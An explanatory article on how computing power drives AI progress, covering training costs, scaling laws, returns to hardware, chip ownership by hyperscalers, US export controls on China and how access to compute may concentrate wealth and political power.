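# Computing power, AI progress and the distribution of wealth and political power

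## What do computing power, AI progress and power over others mean here?

Computing power (compute) is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Developers need it both to build AI systems and to run them, and it comes from expensive chips in large data centres. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that the compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Having compute may also make it easier to get more, because an actor with more chips gets better AI, which brings income and influence that help it buy more chips. How far this cycle goes depends on how much each step yields. If the yields are high enough, AI progress could keep speeding itself up, or one company or state could gain a growing lead over all the others, and either could happen without the other.

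Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most policy reports mentioned hardware only as a trigger for technical progress. He argued that hardware also helps determine who controls the technology and who benefits from it.

### Chips and operations

A modern AI system is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. This mostly takes multiplication and addition, and many of the calculations are independent of one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes sooner than a chip that does a few very quickly. Engineers designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images, which also requires many small, independent calculations. Hwang treats its later role in AI as something of a historical accident.

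The unit of compute is the operation, one multiplication or addition of two numbers. The literature writes FLOP, for floating-point operation. FLOP measure an amount of work, as kilometres measure a distance, and a chip's speed comes in FLOP per second. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, give the peak speed of Nvidia's H800 chip as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, just under a million billion. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Denain and Wu assume that developers get only 15 to 35 percent of the peak in the main phase of training. They turn operations into money with this formula:

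cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 112 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $225 million. With 50,000 chips, the run takes about 94 days. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about five times as many operations.

An actor's hardware stock is the set of chips and data centres it owns or can rent at a given time. Renting is common. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Since chips differ in speed, Epoch AI counts stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. It estimates that OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90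 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million.

The number of operations the world's computers can perform is an imperfect measure of how useful they are. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, that number grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold.

### Training, running and experimenting

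Training sets the parameters. The system makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce it. This repeats an enormous number of times. A large run uses tens of thousands of linked chips, often for months, and the developer pays for it once per system. Running a trained system, called inference, costs little per answer, but the total cost grows with the number of users and questions. Experiments are tests and smaller training runs that researchers use to find out which ideas to include in the next large run, and many of them fail.

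The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a fairly small share of what developers spend on research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The final run's share of computing operations is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

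Looking only at final training runs can therefore give a misleading picture of the trend. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

The rest goes to serving customers, and the share varies between developers. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The remainder includes Anthropic's internal use of its own model, Claude. The boundary between research and inference is becoming less clear, because Claude is running inference for research purposes when it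 writes code for the next Claude.

### Effective compute

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Software progress is any improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, data, training methods or anything else besides more or better chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Suppose a developer doubles its chips and finds a training method that reaches the same result with a third of the operations. Its effective compute is now 2 × 3 = 6 times what it was, so it can train a system that would have needed six times its original number of chips under the old method.

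Multiplying hardware by software efficiency is a simplification. "Three times as efficient" can mean that training a system of given ability takes a third of the operations, or that running one does. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, admit that it is unclear how to weigh such efficiency gains against new abilities, or against each other. The efficiency factor can also depend on the amount of hardware. They give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. A developer might then find its software three times as efficient partly because it had doubled its chips. Splitting the total gain into a factor of 2 for hardware and 3 for software would then attribute to software some of the gain due to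 hardware.

### Which progress?

Effective compute is an input to AI progress, and researchers measure the output in several ways. The most technical measure is prediction error, such as how badly a language model guesses the next word of a text. It falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. Benchmark indices combine the scores from many tests into one number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Researchers can also count research output, such as new algorithms or published findings, or look at what customers pay.

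These measures need not move together. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch AI's general index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. The length of tasks a system can complete can grow quickly while its error rate falls slowly, because a single mistake may ruin a long task. A system that errs on 2 percent of steps has about even odds of finishing a 34-step task without a mistake. If it errs on 1 percent, it has about the same odds on a 69-step task. That improvement can be described as either halving the errors or doubling the ability, and "AI progress is accelerating" can be true by one measure and false by another over the same months.

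### Elasticity and returns

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Returns to hardware are the elasticity of a stated output with respect to hardware. If this elasticity has the same value e at every scale, output is proportional to hardware raised to the power e.

Suppose a firm with 100,000 chips and $10 billion in yearly revenue doubles its chips and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of 0.5, revenue rises by a factor of 2^0.5, to about $14.1 billion. Returns are diminishing because revenue grows less than in proportion to chips. With an elasticity of 1, revenue doubles to $20 billion, and returns are constant. With an elasticity of 1.5, revenue reaches about $28.3 billion, and returns are increasing.

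"Stated output" matters in that definition because whether AI shows diminishing returns to hardware depends on which output is measured. Hardware may have diminishing returns in benchmark points but increasing returns in revenue, if customers pay a large premium for the best system. An index without a natural zero has no meaningful elasticity. Adding 1,000 points to every score on Epoch AI's index, for example, would leave the ranking and the gaps unchanged but shrink every percentage change.

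A different number, called r in the literature, is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Chan and colleagues count only labour as effort and hold the chips roughly fixed, so an estimate of r cannot replace an estimate of returns to hardware. The critical value is 1 for both because, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), if doubling the inputs to a feedback loop more than doubles the output, the next doubling has more than twice as much to draw on and arrives sooner.

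### Wealth, political power and the loop

Wealth is the value of what an actor owns, minus what it owes. Income is what it receives over a period, and an actor can have much of one and little of the other. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026), but it had $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Most of that money came from investors.

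Political power is the ability to get outcomes against the resistance of others. Money helps, but a rich company has less power if its government can take away its chips. Heim and colleagues stress that chips, as physical goods, are easier to take away than data or algorithms. Unlike wealth, power is also relative. If every actor's resources double, all of them are richer, but none can overrule the others more easily.

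With these terms the loop has four steps:

1. Money buys or rents hardware.
2. Hardware raises capability, through bigger training runs, more copies of a system at work, and more experiments.
3. Capability brings income and influence.
4. Income and influence secure more hardware. Influence counts here because governments can subsidise access to chips or restrict it.

The elasticities of the steps multiply. Suppose 1 percent more money buys 1 percent more hardware, which raises capability by 0.5 percent, and each percent of capability adds 1.5 percent to income. The full loop then has an elasticity of 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. An actor with 10 percent more money than its rival ends up with only about 7 percent more income, if nothing else differs between them, and its advantage shrinks with each round. If the last step yielded 2.5 percent instead of 1.5, the product would be 1.25 and the advantage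 would grow. An advantage can therefore grow even when one step has diminishing returns.

Anthropic's accounts illustrate this loop within one firm, and also how hard it is to measure. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its compute bill rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, a factor of 3.8, while its revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion, a factor of 14. By Tom's Hardware's count, it has since signed contracts for roughly $800 billion more in capacity. A naive calculation (the logarithm of 14 divided by the logarithm of 3.8) gives an elasticity of revenue with respect to compute spending of about 2, which would mean strongly increasing returns. This estimate is unreliable because Anthropic's software improved over the same year, and demand for AI grew for reasons unrelated to its chips. But the company reports that demand has consistently exceeded its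 supply of compute, so extra chips would surely have brought some extra sales. The accounts therefore support a positive elasticity but don't establish its size.

### Capability explosion and power explosion

The idea that AI progress might run away goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The explosion is less certain than Good claimed, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, in which case the process would fizzle out. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment,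 meaning how much new thinking capacity results from putting AI labour into better algorithms or more computing power.

A capability explosion, the broader name for what Good had in mind, is AI progress that keeps speeding up because AI itself drives it. A single jump to a faster but steady pace would not count. Chan and colleagues apply the term when advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that many recent models describe something narrower, in which AI becomes cheaper to run and so more plentiful, but no smarter. He calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion.

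A power explosion is a self-reinforcing rise in one actor's share of total wealth, capability or influence until that actor dominates the others. A capability explosion doesn't necessarily cause one. For example, two developers might hold 60 and 40 percent of the world's AI capability. If both double their capability every year, then every month, then every week, capability explodes but their shares stay the same. A power explosion can also happen while total capability grows by only a few percent a year, if the larger developer uses its profits to outbid the smaller one for each new batch of chips until it holds 95 percent of the total.

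The first may lead to the second. Ord warns that faster progress would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Some developers seem to plan along similar lines. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Chan and colleagues also worry about a runaway leader, but note that the spread of capabilities and technology to other actors could help preserve checks on power.

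## Why would access to hardware decide who gains from AI, and who has it now?

The loop starts with money buying hardware. The argument that hardware then decides who gains from AI has four premises:

1. More compute yields more capable AI.
2. Compute is rival and excludable. A chip that is busy training one company's model can't train another's, and its owner can keep everyone else off it. Algorithms, datasets and trained models are different, because anyone who gets hold of one can copy it almost for free.
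3. Compute on the scale of the frontier costs more than all but a few companies and states can pay.
4. Nothing else makes up for a lack of it.

If all four hold, the rich and the well supplied get better AI first.

The history of the field supports the first premise. Hwang's example is a yearly contest in which programs labelled photographs. No entry got its error rate below 25 percent in 2010 or 2011, but AlexNet, the first neural network in the contest, did in 2012. Neural networks dated from the 1950s, and Hwang argues that a lack of computing power would have held them back even if the data had existed earlier. But a collection of 14 million labelled images also became available in those years, so we can't tell from this episode how much computing power and data each contributed. The premise is also weaker for specialised systems. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing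 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some of these have shown impressive abilities with much less compute than frontier systems use.

Sastry and colleagues defend the second premise at length. They name four properties that set compute apart from the other inputs to AI:

- It is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power.
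- It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller or a government can withhold.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and verify how much they can do.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, because a few companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the finest circuits.

Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to use these properties to see who is developing AI, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. But a government that can do this can also decide who goes without computing power, and they list concentration of power among the risks of their proposal.

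### Talent, data and secret methods

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because talent is scarce too, and a researcher can usually work for only one company at a time. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and compute as others already had, so the gain came from people. A company with better researchers might therefore beat one with more chips.

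An advantage in hardware should last longer than an equally large advantage in talent, because talent moves faster. A researcher can resign and take what they know to a rival within weeks, while a rival without a data centre may need years to build one. This is a better argument for the importance of hardware than the usual one, that researchers need chips to test their ideas. That need only shows that talent and hardware are complements, since chips are equally useless without people who know what to run on them.

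Hardware alone isn't enough to build the best AI models. Microsoft and Amazon own some of the largest chip fleets, yet according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, their AI labs appear much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. Epoch AI presumes that the Google and Meta labs also use much more compute, so the gap may not be due to talent alone. Anthropic used about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet the two companies' best models scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's indices in September 2026.

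Data is easy to copy, but a company can keep its own data, such as its users' conversations, private. Much of the rest is for sale. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the whole data-labelling market in 2023, far less than the largest buyers now spend on chips. Developers are also investing in ways to produce training data with less human labour. Hwang pointed out as early as 2018 that compute can substitute for data. Where this works, a developer with spare chips can make up for a shortage of data.

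A secret method that improves efficiency multiplies the effective compute a developer gets from its chips. If a developer with 300,000 chips has a secret that triples its efficiency, it can match a rival that has 900,000 chips but not the secret. If the secret leaks, the rival's efficiency also triples, and the rival is ahead three to one. A developer with the secret but no chips has no effective compute. Secrets can therefore let a developer catch or pass rivals with more hardware, but only for a time, and only if it already has a lot of hardware itself.

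So the fourth premise is too strong as stated. Talent and secret methods can make up for having somewhat less hardware, though not for having almost none.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

*Largest AI Data Center* reproduces an Epoch AI estimate that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies, called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that date, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google has the largest share, around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* About three quarters of Google's share is TPUs, which it designs itself.

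The companies that own the most chips are often not the ones that use them to build the best models. Epoch AI also estimates how much compute the five leading developers used in December 2025. The third column shows each estimate as a share of the 20.2 million total.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share of all sold | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 8.6% | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
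| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 7.8% | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 5.9% | Rents from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 4.9% | Parent company, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 3.0% | Mostly its own |

Together they used about 30 percent. The estimates are rough (the interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and some of the chips sold were not yet running. The other 70 percent went to uses such as choosing advertisements, ranking posts and serving thousands of smaller cloud customers. The leading developers can therefore still increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows, by taking over compute from other uses. Epoch AI expects their share may grow much larger within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

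Renting computing power allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to reach the top of this table without first becoming rich enough to build data centres, but it makes them dependent on companies that are often competitors. Google supplies Anthropic while its own lab competes with Anthropic, and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, rents capacity to both. The owner of the chips can charge more or refuse to renew when the contract ends. It also earns rent whichever model customers prefer, so it receives some of the gains when a company renting its chips builds better AI.

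The largest single sites can now draw about as much power as a city. San Diego, for example, uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first as of November, with computing hardware that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, which supports the claim that compute is detectable. However, only about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Microsoft plans to bring a site in Wisconsin to 2,263 megawatts by 2028.

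### What is left for everyone else

All five hyperscalers are American, so American companies own at least 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The other 29 percent belongs to smaller American cloud companies, SpaceXAI, all companies in China and everyone else. Epoch AI sorts owners by headquarters, and American companies put some of their data centres abroad, so the share of chips located in the United States may be lower. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Frontier training is even more concentrated by country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

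Epoch AI counts universities and most governments under "Other", so their exact share is unknown. A university that spent $10 million a year at $2 per chip-hour could keep about 570 chips running, or one for every 3,000 that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. It could study small models, but the 10²⁶-operation training run described earlier would take more than twenty years on those chips.

The gap will probably widen, judging by spending plans. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the four biggest buyers expected at the end of October to spend a total of $720–740 billion on capital goods in 2026, mostly for AI. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter alone, the four spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

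Even these companies are close to the limit of what they can pay for out of income. The five hyperscalers, including Oracle, spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, while the others drew on reserves or raised money. Access to hardware at this scale therefore now depends partly on investors' confidence, and even a profitable company falls behind without it.

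### The companies that make the chips

Buyers also depend on a few suppliers. According to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and those designed by Google and Amazon, mainly for their own data centres, provide most of the rest. AMD and China's Huawei have smaller shares.

Companies such as Nvidia design chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them in factories called fabs. TSMC made the equivalent of 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The fabs get much of their equipment from ASML, a Dutch company, and wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. At each stage, a buyer needs a place in the queue as well as money. A government with influence over one of these few companies can also cut off customers abroad, as the United States has tried to do to China.

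### American export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began deciding licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. Exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China remain illegal.

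Few H200s seem to have reached Chinese data centres by this route. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong in November, waiting for permission from Beijing, which restricts imports to push its companies towards Chinese chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). China's shortage is therefore partly the result of its own government's policy. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so this idle stock has roughly as much computing power as everything SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

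On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China. These sales had brought in $2.4 billion in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue (CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). US policy hasn't changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three days later that he expected H200 sales to stay legal (IBTimes' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*). President Trump has suggested that the United States could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once better chips exist (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

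Chinese companies have also been renting banned chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Under a rule the Bureau issued on 16 November, exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 17 years on that many chips.

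The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of smuggling, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. It doesn't cover rented computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Operators that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to get a licence.

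It is too early to tell how well this will work. Some chips got past earlier controls. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, some of China's best developers obtained hardware that no one could legally ship to them. Excludability is a matter of degree, and it is probably much easier for a government to stop a rival from openly building a million-chip data centre with American chips than to stop every shipment or rental contract.

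The controls also mean that wealth doesn't guarantee access to chips. Large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance can afford Blackwell chips but aren't allowed to buy them. The United Arab Emirates is also rich, but it got easier access to American chips only in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it into a more favoured group for exports.

### Why it helps to buy early

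A buyer with money and permission still has to wait, and larger orders take longer. Epoch AI estimated the wait at each scale, using figures from around mid-2025:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
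| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Waits get longer as the number of chips grows, because each increase in scale runs into a new shortage. Cloud companies keep hundreds or a few thousand chips available at short notice. Tens of thousands have to be bought, which takes time for negotiation and delivery. Beyond that, existing buildings and power connections run out, and eventually so does capacity at the chip factories, or fabs. A new fab takes two or three years to build, plus time for permits and preparation.

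Epoch AI estimates, as a rule of thumb, that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, though it says the effect could be around half as large. It calculates that a developer that would otherwise have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 would have it around 2035.

That slowdown hasn't yet appeared in the largest data centres. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to be completed in late 2029 or 2030, but it now projects 2028. These cases test only the middle rows of the table, and nobody has yet had to wait for a $300 billion expansion of fabs to supply a single developer.

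Long waits for chips favor developers who ordered first. Suppose one developer receives a million H100-equivalents when the world has 20 million, and a second orders the same number that day but waits two years for delivery. If the world's total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be about 135 million by then, and the second developer's chips will make up 0.7 percent of it instead of 5 percent. The first developer's share will also have fallen to 0.7 percent, but that developer will have had two years to train models, run experiments and make sales while the second waited. If both could have rented a million chips immediately, the first developer's head start would have lasted only days.

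Early buyers can also reserve capacity that doesn't exist yet. At the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that had not begun and other obligations, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Not all of this is for AI chips, but newcomers can't buy whatever future production it does cover. Large customers can still face delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

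Long waits for hardware keep newcomers from reaching the top quickly, but they also slow the leader's own growth. Waits grow with scale, so a small developer can multiply its hardware by ten much sooner than a giant can. By Epoch AI's table, going from $30 million to $300 million takes about half a year, while going from $30 billion to $300 billion takes four or five years. Early buyers also have to guess demand years ahead. If customers don't come, early buyers still have to pay for the hardware, and latecomers may get the same capacity at a discount. Many investors are worried about this. In Bank of America's November survey, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

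## How much capability does more training hardware buy?

A developer that has its chips can use them to train a bigger model on more data. The best-studied result is a lower prediction error. In the scaling laws, error falls as a power of training compute:

error = floor + k × C^(−a)

C is the number of operations in the training run, and k is a constant. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The small exponent a determines how fast the rest of the error shrinks. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) cites values of about 0.05 to 0.15 for a wide selection of models.

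With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts 11 percent of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, and about a hundred times with an exponent of 0.15.

The floor makes total error fall even more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the floor was 1.9 and the exponent 0.093. With those values, if a model's total error is 2.5, more compute can reduce only 0.6 of it, and ten times the compute brings the total down to about 2.38.

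The exponent is small partly because extra compute has to be split between a larger model and more data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes four times the compute. If error scales with model size to the power −b, and with data to the same power, it scales with compute only to the power −b/2.

### How the laws changed

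Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the error of language models fell as a power law in model size, data and compute over several orders of magnitude. They advised developers to expand their models faster than their datasets. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same pace, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model in their study. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later work traced the mistake in the 2020 study to its small models, its omission of some parameters from the count, and its use of the same warm-up length in every run.

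Both teams found a power law, but Kaplan's recipe wasted compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, a developer following it would have needed 3.7 times as many operations to get the same result. The waste was smaller in smaller runs, which may be why nobody noticed it at first.

Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Here researchers usually measure the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

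pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

In the curve, R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on mathematics problems, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results stayed close to the prediction.

The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of extra hardware would have brought the old recipe to 0.61. Some recipes that looked better with little computing power also did worse when given much more.

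Well below the ceiling, the S-curve is nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Shen and colleagues use this straight-line approximation in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate. They also found that a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning is a good guide to its performance afterwards, so a small cut in error can still matter for the finished system.

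It is hard to predict when the line will bend. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both curves to two training runs and found little difference between the curves. When they extended the runs to almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that mixed mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. The models had 14 billion parameters, and a frontier developer with a different training recipe may be much nearer to its ceiling or much further from it.

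### The same gain in different units

Whether these curves show strongly diminishing returns depends on the unit used to measure capability. Suppose tripling the training compute doubles the length of the tasks that a system can complete. The elasticity of task length with respect to compute is then log 2 ÷ log 3, or about 0.63. If prediction error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, the same tripling cuts error by only 5 percent. Both can be true of the same system, since small cuts in error add up over a long task.

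An elasticity of 0.63 is close to one of the available estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, trained with the same algorithms and data. Their average over three families of Meta's Llama models is

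score = 0.168 × ln C + constant

Ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to the score. They also found that task length, as METR measures it, grows in proportion to e^(3.69 × score). Together, these results give an elasticity of task length with respect to compute of 0.62, so 1% more compute raises task length by about 0.62%.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got 0.45 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of models. They used Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and the calculation from Ho and colleagues' results gives 0.44 for Llama 3.1 alone. The two older Llama families give 0.66 and 0.74. So task length seems to show diminishing returns to training compute, though far milder ones than prediction error does.

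The value of a benchmark score could behave differently again. If value grows exponentially with the score, and the score rises with the logarithm of compute, then value is a power of compute:

value ∝ e^(g × score) = e^(g × 0.168 × ln C) = C^(0.168g)

The constant g measures how strongly value responds to the score. Returns are diminishing if g is below about 6, constant if it is about 6, and increasing if it is higher. The table shows how each measure would change with ten times the training compute if algorithms stayed the same.

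| Output | Effect of ten times the compute | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible prediction error | Falls 11% | −0.05 | Exponent of 0.05 |
| Capability score | Rises 0.39 points | None, as the scale has no natural zero | Ho and colleagues |
| Task length | 2.8 times as long | 0.45 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Task length | 4.2 times as long | 0.62 | Ho and colleagues |
| Value | 3 times as high | 0.48 | Assumes 0.39 points triples value |
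| Value | 10 times as high | 1 | Assumes 0.39 points multiplies value by 10 |
| Value | 30 times as high | 1.48 | Assumes 0.39 points multiplies value by 30 |

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the average score per game or task of agents trained by reinforcement learning doesn't follow a smooth curve and is hard to extrapolate. A version of the Elo rating, which chess players use, rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. An Elo lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If ten times the compute added 200 points, the odds of beating a fixed opponent would therefore grow with the square root of compute, while if it added 600 points, they would grow faster than compute.

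Anyone who argues that small models will converge on large ones because returns diminish therefore needs to specify which returns they mean. The loop depends on returns measured in revenue or research output, rather than benchmark scores or prediction error, because a developer can spend revenue on chips and use research to improve its next system. Scaling laws don't measure revenue or research output.

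Estimating research output from task length requires further assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as many tasks that can only partly replace one another, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Given his assumption about how easily tasks can replace one another, halving the share left to people raises a developer's maximum research output about sixfold, provided it has enough compute to run its AI on all the other tasks.

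If this share halves whenever task length doubles, Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.45 implies that the limit on research grows as training compute to the power 1.16, which means increasing returns. If task length has to quadruple to halve the share, the exponent is only 0.58. The same scaling data fit both cases, which differ in how many research tasks are long.

### How much of the progress came from hardware?

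These elasticities describe what would happen if only hardware changed. In practice, algorithms have improved while training runs have grown, both fairly steadily, so we can't tell from the rise in capability alone how much each contributed.

Douglas and Verstyuk approached the problem with five decades of mostly American data. They used a production function, an equation economists use to relate inputs to output:

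output = productivity × (computing power)^0.2 × (workers)^0.8

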